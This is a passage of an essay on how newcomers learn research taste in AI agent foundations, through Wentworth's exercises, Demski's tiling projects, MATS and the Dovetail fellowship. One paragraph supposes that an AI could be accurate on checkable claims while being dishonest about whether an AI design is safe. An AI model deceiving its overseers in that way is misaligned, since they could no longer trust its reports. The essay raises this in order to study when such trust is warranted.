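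Readers of *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, which Wentworth posted that September, worried that this sort of training encourages deference. Jan Kulveit thought alignment research had probably already suffered from too many people having an imaginary Yudkowsky on their shoulder. Wentworth replied that the exercise was meant to keep his views separate from the fellows' own. When he disagreed with a fellow, they sometimes answered that their John model had predicted it, so they had anticipated his view without adopting it. He also said he otherwise gave fellows little direct feedback on their ideas, so that they wouldn't make a habit of deferring to him.

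Radford Neal pointed out that an expert's reason for dismissing an idea may be mistaken, and that a newcomer will find it easier to question that reason in a paper than in conversation with a mentor. Learning to predict a mentor's verdicts doesn't reduce this drawback of personal contact, because a student can predict them without understanding the reasons behind them.

### Did it work?

Wentworth guesses that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and that the summer program saved the median fellow about three of those years. He calls this impression "very tentative and subjective." The program had no comparison group, and Wentworth both designed the training and judged whether the fellows' ideas had improved.

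His standard for a bad idea was also open to dispute. The most common bad idea, in his view, was to train an AI to help align AI, which he thought about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning suggested first. Evan Hubinger, another MATS mentor, replied that such ideas were reasonable but were whole research topics rather than solutions. They look better now that AI models can do some research. So some of the three years may have been time saved in coming to agree with Wentworth.

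The autumn participant's account is more modest. Some prompts were very effective at producing interesting ideas, especially the boundary session and an assignment to learn and explain a piece of mathematics slightly beyond one's grasp. Others failed. In one, fellows had to imagine a computer that could finish any program instantly, then write a program for it that would, for example, find the goals inside a neural network. The participant couldn't think how to begin. The experimental week, which involved analyzing a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, was too hard for several people, and another fellow remembered struggling with the same exercises. The participant came away preferring theory and writing to experiments.

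Wentworth agreed that many exercises had needed more time. During the summer program he had already written in *MATS Models* that producing researchers with skills like his would take more like a year, with much more technical study and long attempts at problems everyone else had failed to solve. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems. He also said he didn't know whether the workshops taught the skills in a lasting way, and nobody seems to have tested the fellows later to find out.

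### What the fellows did next

A few fellows' later careers are on record. MATS features one of them on its website, Thomas Larsen, who was in Wentworth's stream in summer 2022 and then in one led by Soares. Larsen says MATS helped him learn more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Without it, he says, he would have been studying a branch of theory because he liked the mathematics, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He seems to have gained research taste, but it led him away from theory. He continued his work at MIRI, then left to found an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and is now at the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) lists him as first author of a scenario for how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence.

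At least one person did stay in agent foundations. Jeremy Gillen, who worked with Larsen in Wentworth's stream, is now on the new team at Resolution with Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat. Johannes C. Mayer, probably the Johannes who helped write about choosing a project, has also stayed close to the subject. In a later post, Mayer recommends a simple notation for the early stage of research, when the hardest part is often "figuring out what the problem even is."

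We can't tell from these cases what the exercises contributed, since Larsen and Gillen both went on to MIRI and had other teachers. But if even one or two of a dozen fellows became lasting researchers in agent foundations, that is a useful addition to a field of a few dozen people. Larsen's path also shows that someone with better judgment about what matters may decide against theory, as MIRI's leaders did.

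In 2022 Wentworth already valued his own research more than expanding the training, and hoped to hand most of the teaching to others. He now works mainly on natural abstraction, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that very different minds will end up using them. *The Plan* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time even a superintelligence could predict the gas only from its energy, volume and number of molecules. Any mind that wants to predict the gas therefore has reason to use those three quantities.

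Wentworth regards his work on natural latents as the first solid progress on this problem. He is looking for the next advance in the properties of physical systems and in how trained neural networks represent them. One reader, who hadn't followed the details since 2024, thought he had jumped to a general theory from too few examples and should study particular concepts more slowly.

He also has a cheaper way to get help than training people. In May 2025 a post on his LessWrong page offered $500 plus another $500 for settling a mathematical question about natural latents. Wentworth and his colleague had already chosen the question, so anyone who could do the mathematics could try to settle it without knowing why it mattered.

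## Abram Demski's students, from AI Safety Camp to MATS

While Wentworth trained his fellows with exercises, Abram Demski has mostly taught people by letting them join his unfinished research. He worked at MIRI until its agent foundations team left in mid-2024, so his students are among the few newcomers who have learned directly from a member of that team.

### Without a salary

Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that ended his job, then on applying for grants and other jobs. In August he had been out of work for just over a month and had no funding. He set up a Patreon page so people could pay him directly. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that he was mostly setting aside his worries about money for now so he could return to research. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly what he had been doing.

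In November he offered to lead a project at AI Safety Camp, from January 11 to April 27, 2025, for volunteers who could spare ten hours a week. He was unemployed, and nobody was paying him for this work. MIRI had pursued tiling for over a decade, but he explained in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of no one else who had worked on it and still did. The field also had many unpublished results and ideas, and he wanted to get a few people far enough along to make progress with them.

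Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he began raising money for 2027. MATS now lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, and he is also on Resolution's new team.

### When to trust another agent

Demski asks when one agent can trust another, including a later version of itself. Answers could show when an AI system will not interfere with human decisions, and they provide a test for theories of rational choice. A theory passes, or "tiles," if an agent that follows it would not change itself to follow a different one. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says most existing theories fail this test.

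A well-known puzzle shows how a theory can fail. Somebody who can predict your behavior tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that takes this into account has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

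½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and being one that refuses is worth nothing. An agent that expects this game and can rewrite itself will therefore make sure that it pays. Its original way of deciding does not tile.

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent avoids the problem by following the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed. Demski's camp project aimed to develop theories of this kind and prove that they tile.

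An agent can also pass the test too easily if it is given foresight that no real agent has. MIRI researchers once worked out how agents could reason about each other using a "reflective oracle," which makes trust easy because it can predict the output of any computation, including the agent's own.

One commenter on the announcement suggested starting with a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, adding a small flaw, and studying how the flawed version could correctly restore the original. The commenter expected this to keep the hard part of the problem, but it probably doesn't, because tic-tac-toe is so small that the flawed program could check every position and wouldn't need trust. The commenter's next step, widening the gap between the two programs, would bring back the need for trust and the difficulty Demski started from.

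Some of Demski's judgments are harder to explain. He told another commenter that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions." A reader can learn from this which approach he prefers, but not how to recognize a suspicious-looking solution.

*Working through a small tiling result* gives a worked example, in which an agent counts as good if it takes a chocolate and admits only good successors. The first attempt to formalize this definition fails because of Löb's theorem. The author suspects that the mistake was requiring a proof of fixed length to guarantee future proofs of any length, and tries a version that handles each new successor as it arises. A logician can check that the first version fails, but the author had to guess which part to change.

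Demski has since changed the problem himself. For the summer 2026 program, MATS described a plan that began with an agent trusting itself. Applicants would ideally know updateless decision theory and, less importantly, logical induction. By November, MATS had posted a new description in which Demski gives lower priority to questions about perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. One logical inductor, the market-like reasoner from Garrabrant's paper, represents human scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

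As a simple illustration, let H(φ) be the probability the human inductor gives to a claim φ, and A(φ) the probability the AI inductor gives it. Complete trust in the AI's beliefs would mean

H(φ | A(φ) = p) = p,

so if people learn that the AI considers a claim 95 percent likely, they do too. They might come to trust it this way after seeing that about 95 in 100 of such claims turned out to be true. But that record covers only claims people could check. They may be unable to check "this AI design is safe" until it is too late, and an AI could be accurate about the first kind of claim and wrong or dishonest about the second.

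A student has to find an assumption that connects the two kinds. Assuming that the AI is equally reliable about everything makes the theorem easy to prove but useless, while nothing follows from an assumption that is too weak. Most of the judgment in the project goes into finding an assumption between these extremes that a real AI system might satisfy.

The new model also uses agents that update on what they learn, so it does not address the flaw in the coin game. Demski accepts simplifications like this at first to make progress, and no theorem can show which ones are acceptable. Applicants who had prepared from the earlier description would have studied a subject he was about to set aside, while people who talked to him every week presumably heard why he was doing so.

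### The weekly group

Four students joined the camp project: Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. At ten hours a week from January to late April, each would have spent about 150 hours on it, though presumably much of that without Demski. A few other people came to the weekly meetings.

On April 24, 2025, the group presented an overview of its thinking. Most of the students planned to continue, and the meetings were still going in January 2026, when anyone interested could ask to join. By then, someone who came every week could have attended about fifty meetings. Outside research organizations, no other arrangement in agent foundations seems to have given newcomers such long contact with someone from MIRI's team.

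Demski recorded most of the project's meetings, hoping to publish videos that explained his research. He dislikes listening to himself talk, so he found it hard to edit the recordings or even review other people's edits. In January 2026 he began posting them almost unedited. This may help viewers learn research taste, because an editor would probably cut the false starts, though viewers can't interrupt to ask why an idea was a false start.

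### The MATS stream

MATS fellows work full-time, so they can make much faster progress than camp volunteers. By default, Demski meets each fellow alone for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting, which outside collaborators may join. The MATS program lasted ten weeks in autumn 2026 and will last twelve in winter 2027, from January 19 to April 10. If Demski keeps to his default, each fellow's contact hours would be:

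| | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with Demski | 10 | 12 |
| In the group | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 36 |

The newest description of the stream lists one to two hours alone with Demski each week, which could bring the totals to 40 and 48. MATS asks for 40 hours of work a week, according to its *Summer 2026* page, so a fellow who meets with Demski for three hours a week spends 7.5 percent of that time with him.

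Demski's fellows see less of him between meetings than MIRI's juniors would have. MATS listed him in Grand Rapids during the summer program, while most fellows work in Berkeley. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs another MATS stream, and its fellows work in ARC's office. According to MATS, a typical ARC fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. That is about ten hours a week, more than three times the contact Demski offers. MATS also provides research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with strategy, but few of them are likely to know details such as why a tiling proof failed in 2015.

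Demski and the fellows discuss the current state of his research and what interests them, and aim to settle on a topic by the second week. This gives the fellows some guided practice in choosing a problem and leaves them eight to ten weeks to find flaws in their choice. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of extension applicants. An extension is probably more valuable in theoretical research than in most subjects, because it gives a fellow time to abandon one approach and try another.

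But fellows also have to produce something by the end of the main program, such as a paper, a report or a formal result. AFFINE's organizers think programs that expect output within months push newcomers to accept someone else's framing too early. MATS partly allows for this by expecting many theory fellows to continue refining their results afterward. Still, Demski's fellows start from his framing, and ten weeks is a short time to find a better one.

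### Philosophy times mathematics

Demski looks for people who can read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility. Beyond that, he describes quality of fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill." By this rule, someone with moderate skill in both would be a better fit than someone very strong in one and very weak in the other. But Demski says that a person with excellent philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could still be an acceptable fit, as could the reverse.

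The philosopher would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. In the example of the two inductors, they might see at once that a record of checkable claims isn't enough, but not be able to tell whether a proposed assumption solves the problem. The mathematician might lack the research taste to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. They could correctly prove that people should trust an AI that is equally reliable about everything, without noticing that they had assumed what they needed to show.

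A commenter asked Demski in 2024 which of the two skills limited his work more. He replied that he had set out several smaller goals that people could treat as mathematics problems, but that new tiling theorems need new ideas, which take philosophical skill. AI has since become much better at mathematics. If the rule is right, this helps philosophically strong students most. If AI assistance raised a student's effective mathematical score from 2 to 6, the product would rise from 18 to 54 for a student with a philosophical score of 9, but only from 4 to 12 for one with a philosophical score of 2.

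### The theory track

Demski's stream is part of the MATS theory track, most of which is not agent foundations. The latest MATS description of the track covers eight streams. Three, including ARC's, look for mathematical explanations of how neural networks work or learn. The others deal with AI welfare, reasoning about questions that have no clear right answer, AI systems that can prove their outputs correct, and how several agents model, threaten or merge with each other. Only the last is close to Demski's work, and its mentor plans to spend about two days a week with fellows in person.

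One criterion for the track is a willingness to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work," which would suit agent foundations well. But participants are more likely to study neural networks.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 selected theory. Of these, 600 passed the first stage, 229 reached the stage of applying to particular mentors, 75 were ranked by at least one mentor, and 36 received offers. The offer rate was 5.2 percent, close to the 5.7 percent for all applicants.

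Applicants could select several tracks, and an offer counts under every track the person selected. The offers listed for the five tracks therefore add up to 186, although only 126 people received one. Some of the 36 people counted under this track may have gone to work on experiments instead of theory, and only some of the theorists would have joined Demski.

In *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, MATS also checked whether mentors' rankings agreed with its general score for applicants. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.15 for the 13 people Demski ranked and −0.52 for the six ARC ranked.

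MATS designed both the score and its research-taste test for empirical research. Research skills make up 50 percent of the score, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Mathematics is a fifth of technical execution, or 7 percent of the total, and philosophical skill is not scored separately. By Demski's rule, the score should predict his choices poorly.

But 13 people are too few to confirm this. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.65, so the score might be useless to Demski or fairly helpful. Everyone on his list had also passed earlier rounds, so their scores probably varied less than those of the whole pool, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Even a low correlation wouldn't show that Demski chooses well because, as MATS points out, a mentor who departs from the score may be seeing something it misses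 or may be ranking on noise.

### Prizewinning mentors

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to measure a mentor's effect on a much larger scale in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. They used records of 37,157 mentors and students who published 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They matched each mentor who later won a scientific prize with others who never won one but had similar careers up to that point, based on 11 measures including field, citations, university rank and number of students.

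Students who graduated before their mentor's prize were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as students of the matched mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The figures were similar, at 5.7 and 4.3, for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, too early for anyone to have favored them because of it. After adjusting for other differences, such as citations of the students' own work, the advantage fell to 2.1 times for prizes and 1.4 times for the Academy.

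Ma and colleagues suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions. This is close to research taste, but they did not measure it directly, and other explanations fit their data.

The main difficulty is selection, because matching makes the mentors similar on paper but the students still chose whom to work with. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* cites the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. Most had been quite selective in choosing a mentor, and many had worked under a laureate, generally before either had won. A student who can recognize an exceptional scientist before that scientist wins a prize may already have good taste.

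Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students differed in ability. The groups' first jobs were at universities of almost identical rank, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference. These are reasonable checks on general ability, but neither measures how well a student recognizes a good problem or a good mentor.

In about the first ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other group, and they overtook that group only later. If good mentoring takes this long to show results, an early count of papers may make the worse program look better.

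Students also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. That supports another of AFFINE's objections to ordinary mentoring, that it doesn't encourage initiative. However, part of the finding may be a side effect of success. Someone with a long career will usually write many papers after leaving their mentor, which lowers the share they wrote together regardless of what the mentor taught them.

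Independence also has a drawback in a field as small as agent foundations. If Demski's best students applied his judgment to other subjects, they would count as successes by these measures, but tiling might still have only one researcher.

The stage at which people meet a mentor may matter too. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields. Postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success than doctoral supervisors did. Selection is a problem here as well, since the best doctoral students can choose among the best postdoctoral positions. But if the finding is right, Demski may do more good by taking people with some research experience than by taking complete beginners.

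### What the students have produced

The camp project's clearest product is "Understanding Trust," a paper Demski wrote with Hsia and Rapoport for the 2024 ILIAD proceedings. Demski had drafted it before the project began, so it is better evidence that Hsia and Rapoport could improve existing research than that they could choose what to research next.

Demski considers his paper for ODYSSEY, "Communication & Trust," an incremental improvement on the first paper, which treated changing oneself as a special kind of action whose effects are known with certainty. In "Communication & Trust," the agent thinks any action might disrupt its own computation. This is more realistic for an agent that is part of its world, since a robot that reaches for a cup might also knock out its own power cable.

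Rapoport has stayed in the field and now helps train others. MATS's *Lorxus Rapoport* page, which uses Rapoport's online name, lists Rapoport as a research manager for the summer 2026 program who has also led about 30 people in SPAR, another mentoring program. According to the page, fellows go to Rapoport for feedback on research plans and for "the question they were avoiding." AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* lists Rapoport as a confirmed mentor alongside Demski, but the list of mentors AFFINE published afterward does not include Rapoport.

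This looks like the kind of chain that spread Feynman diagrams, but Demski deserves only part of the credit. Rapoport had a doctorate in mathematics, had moved into AI safety full-time in 2023, and had already been a MATS fellow before the camp project started.

Malov, who has a bachelor's degree in physics, is closer to a real newcomer. In a profile from early 2026, he still called himself a "researcher wannabe" in AI safety and agent foundations. AFFINE later thanked him for helping with its spring seminar. It is unclear whether Gabor and Hsia are still in the field.

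None of the four seems to have published a tiling result of their own yet. The summer 2026 MATS fellows finished only in August, and those with extensions may still be working on their first problem. If theory students develop as slowly as the ones Ma and colleagues studied, a fair comparison with people who had no such mentor won't be possible until the mid-2030s.

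## The Dovetail fellowship

Alex Altair entered agent foundations through several of the channels that newcomers use today. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, he has been a MIRI fellow, a MATS fellow and a research lead at AI Safety Camp, and he dropped out of college twice. His list of research problems grew far longer than he could work through alone, so he started a fellowship to recruit help. He called the group Dovetail because he wanted it to be defined by an agenda rather than by a particular set of people.

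### The first four fellows

Altair advertised for fellows in September 2024, about three months after MIRI announced its exit. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow, apparently Alfred Harwood, had stayed on from Altair's camp project. Altair rejected people who weren't really interested in agent foundations, whose interests were too far from his, or whose mathematics was too weak. He also rejected people whose mathematics was too strong for him to help them, and the field may have lost some able recruits as a result.

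Most of what is known about this cohort comes from Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, which he wrote partway through the program. By mid-February 2025 he had paid the fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work, at $25 an hour. Another $3,840 had gone to a website, graphic design, copy-editing and a set of talks. The fellows had written four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers, because Altair didn't think their results merited one yet. The program had lasted three months, and he was extending it by about three more.

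### Three months to get started

Altair's main conclusion was that it takes about three months to bring people into the field. In his camp project in early 2024, participants spent most of three months getting up to speed on AI safety and agent foundations, and had little time left for research. The same thing happened with the fellows he hired that autumn, though they were paid and more committed to the subject.

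Taken literally, this means that theory fellows in programs lasting 10 to 12 weeks, such as MATS or the ten-week ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, would go home just as they became ready to start research. But Dovetail's fellows set their own hours and worked less than Altair had planned. Four fellows shared 960 paid hours, an average of 240 each, or six weeks at 40 hours a week. A full-time MATS fellow works 400 to 480 hours, and would have four to six weeks left for research after the same 240 hours.

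Dovetail has since said in its advertising that it takes about six weeks to learn enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems. The two estimates may describe the same amount of work, although Altair hasn't explained the change. Alternatively, people may need months to absorb unfamiliar ideas, however many hours a day they study. Two small groups under one teacher are too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

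Altair knew of similar programs that did produce papers in three months. He thought most of them involved experiments, where a fellow can train a small model and write up the result, whatever it is. Others had a leader with enough finished research to spin off smaller projects. He also thought the lack of results was partly "a skill issue on my part."

### Explainers for the writer's benefit

Altair assigns explainers both to make the canon easier to read and to teach the fellows who write them. A fellow starting a project is reading unfamiliar papers anyway, and trying to explain one shows them what they don't yet understand.

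A good example is the Good Regulator Theorem, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But according to Dovetail's *Our Writings*, people disagree about whether the paper shows this. Anyone explaining the theorem, rather than just citing it, has to work out what Conant and Ashby proved. Dovetail also proved its own version, for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment.

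Another series begins with *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*. Its second part works through the proofs to show how a reader could have discovered them, and its third part relaxes one of the main assumptions. Writing these parts is closer to practicing research taste than writing an ordinary summary, because the writer has to ask why anyone would try each step and which assumptions matter. The writer gets this practice even if the original discovery may have happened differently.

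Good explainers take a long time to write, and Altair concedes that writing them may take time away from producing new results. A fellow could save that time by having an AI model write the explainer, but would learn much less.

### Four fellows, four projects

The fellows also learned from each other. They began arranging their own meetings to read textbooks and papers, including one on factored space models that Garrabrant coauthored, as well as Wentworth's posts on natural latents. They talked on a Discord server with a few outside researchers, and it became so busy that Altair stopped following every conversation.

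Altair was less happy with how he had assigned the research. He let the fellows work on whatever interested them most, and all four chose different projects. As a result, they collaborated less, and he found it harder to follow what each was doing, which made him less useful to them. The weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, too brief for the fellows to understand each other's work. He later thought some fellows would have been equally happy with another project, so he could have had people work together. He also wished he had asked them to present their projects to each other after a few weeks.

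This matters for teaching taste because a mentor can't correct a choice he doesn't understand. When two fellows share a problem, each also hears the mentor correct the other. Wentworth too regretted giving his apprentice so much freedom. Assigning everyone the same problem would go too far, since fellows would get no practice choosing one. Two problems for four people would have been a reasonable compromise.

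### More money and less time

The next grant came from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Part of ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* program supports tools for building formal models of the world and checking proofs about them. Dovetail's research on world models fits this well.

By then Altair had a partner, Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics from University College London, where he studied feedback loops in quantum mechanics. He discovered agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024, and by September 2025 he was recruiting fellows alongside Altair. Harwood is the clearest example of a newcomer who learned from Altair and then became a teacher.

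They planned for four to six fellows, who would work for ten weeks and might then stay for a year. The group would meet two to five times a week, especially early on, because the research problems, Dovetail warned applicants, can take a long time to explain fully. If each meeting lasted an hour, a fellow would have 20 to 50 contact hours in ten weeks, about as many as one of Demski's MATS fellows. Applicants who passed two interviews received £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal, which they then discussed with Altair and Harwood. Those rejected after this stage still had some practice in choosing a problem and defending it.

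In 2026 Dovetail raised fellows' pay to £30 an hour, from the equivalent of about £17, but gave them less time. ARIA's conditions restricted the program to people living in Britain and required them to finish by mid-August, with an extension only if money allowed. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised it to mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. Dovetail estimated that such people would spend six of their ten weeks getting up to speed. A half-time fellow would work 200 hours in total, fewer than the first fellows had averaged when Altair judged that they had only just caught up.

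The winter cohort, which began in November 2025, gave public talks on Zoom in January and February 2026. Altair later announced another series as the next fellowship ended. Judging by *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, the fellows formed their own views rather than just repeating their seniors'. Margot Stakenborg argued against the idea behind natural latents, that different minds will converge on the same description of the world. In her view, physics itself is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and AI systems resemble each other because people train them in similar ways on similar data. Altair and Harwood had offered one of Wentworth's problems about natural latents as a possible project, so she was questioning part of their agenda.

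### What an agent's choices reveal

Santiago Cifuentes gave the first of these talks, on a theorem about whether capable agents must understand their world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) had shown that an observer can work out how an agent's world behaves just by giving the agent various goals and watching what it does.

Imagine a robot with a lever that works with probability p. The observer doesn't know p. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways:

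- press a red button, then pull the lever 20 times and have it work at most k times;
- press a blue button, then pull the lever 20 times and have it work more than k times.

The robot can't influence the lever, so its best strategy is to press the button for the more likely outcome. If p is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 successes is 42 percent, and the chance of at most 7 is 60 percent. A perfect robot therefore presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onward. The observer sees the switch and estimates p as 7/20, or 0.35. By asking similar questions about every action in every situation, the observer can build a model of the robot's whole world.

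The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in each estimated probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

which shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals.

Their proof requires an agent that never acts at random and can see the complete state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements.

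Cifuentes shows that even an agent that randomizes its choices, perhaps pressing red only 60 percent of the time, must favor the likelier outcome whenever that outcome's chance is above 1/(2(1 − δ)). If δ is 0.2, the threshold is 62.5 percent. The chance of more than 5 successes is 75 percent, so the robot must favor blue at k = 5. The chance of at most 8 is 76 percent, so it must favor red at k = 8. The switch comes at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate of p falls between 0.30 and 0.40. The method fails once δ reaches one half, because the robot could then toss a fair coin every time and reveal nothing about p.

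The result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no deadline. After choosing a button, the robot can wander at random until it happens to have pulled the lever 20 times, so it needs to know p only for its first move. It can even achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals mentioned only things the agent could observe, a perfect agent might not need to know p at all. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for taking too long could also break the theorem.

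Anyone with the right training can check this proof, but deciding whether it captures what people mean by an agent with limited sight takes judgment. Another group, Goyal and Yadav, made a different choice in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume the observer can reset the world and repeat the agent's history, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe rather than of the hidden states.

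Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A lever can work at most 7 times in 20 pulls in 137,980 orders, and the original proof treats each as a separate way to succeed. Cifuentes needs only two, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. If p is 0.35, a perfect robot prefers two failures in a row (42 percent) to one success (35 percent), but prefers one success to three failures in a row (27 percent). These two choices show that p is between 0.318 and 0.382. For agents that don't act at random, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n as the goals get longer, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

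Cifuentes owes some of this work to Dovetail. The group's 2025 advertisement suggested adapting the theorem of Richens and colleagues to "a more plausible set of goals," and the simpler goals partly do that. ARIA's grant to the group paid for the work. The basic method of proof came from Richens and colleagues, and it isn't clear how much Altair and Harwood helped with the rest.

Cifuentes finished the paper on February 4, 2026, about three months after joining, which is as long as Altair once thought people needed just to get started. But the problem was already precise, so a good mathematician could begin with one paper instead of the whole field. The speed supports Wentworth's view that beginners should start on problems that someone else has chosen, though it doesn't show that Cifuentes learned how to choose one.

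### A teacher without results

Altair openly doubted whether he was good enough to lead a group. He had won funding, conferences kept inviting him, and his anonymous feedback was almost all positive. But he had seen other people repeatedly get such things when he thought they didn't deserve them. He couldn't keep up with four technical projects, even ones he had assigned himself. And he admitted, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

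In Collins's study, nobody learned to build a laser from a person who had never built one, so this was a real concern. Altair could still teach newcomers what to read and which questions interest people in the field. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* page notes that researchers broadly agree on those questions, though not on how to answer them. But Altair couldn't yet show that the problems he picked would produce results.

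About a year later, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measured how much an agent's behavior reveals about its world when the agent pursues only one goal. José Faustino had been an undergraduate in the first cohort.

Suppose a world has three states, and the agent can take one of two actions in each. A policy picks an action for every state, so there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. If we start with no idea how the actions work, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, because swapping the effects of the two actions in any state turns a world that suits one policy into a world that suits another. Learning which policy is best therefore gives us log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the world. With n states and m actions, it gives n log₂ m bits. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for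 all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time. Describing a world exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a perfect agent with one goal may need only a rough model of the world.

The 2025 advertisement also lets us check Altair and Harwood's taste, because it lists problems they thought promising before anyone had solved them. A year later, several look like good choices. Cifuentes made progress on the goals in the world-models theorem, and Harwood and colleagues replaced those goals with ordinary rewards. Their paper also extends an older result about control from one time step to many, much as another item on the list suggested. Wentworth and a colleague solved a third problem, about natural latents, just before Harwood and Jeremy Gillen could attempt it.

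But solving a problem doesn't show that it was worth solving. Harwood and colleagues point out that their theorem measures how much an agent must know and implies nothing about how it stores that knowledge, which is what someone inspecting a dangerous AI system would want to know. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for AI agents, cites Cifuentes, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites Harwood and colleagues. These citations by researchers elsewhere are a little evidence that the questions matter to people outside a small group of friends. But some of the credit for this interest belongs to Richens and colleagues, who had already made the subject popular.

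A teacher can evidently pass on taste before results confirm it, since students will work on the problems they are given. Students therefore risk spending years on a bad agenda before anyone finds out. Publishing a dated list of problems at least lets them check the teacher's record later, and other mentors could easily do the same.

Altair's taste also differs from that of MIRI's old team. By early 2025 he had done research for three years, while the most experienced people who left had done it for about ten, and his group's work on world models draws more on Wentworth's ideas than on the Löbian obstacle. Dovetail has begun to study the old team's newer ideas, mostly by reading. Harwood found Eisenstat's paper on condensation difficult and wrote an explainer of it, and Cifuentes commented on the draft. Harwood has also worked through proofs about natural latents with Gillen, who is now Eisenstat's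 colleague at Resolution.
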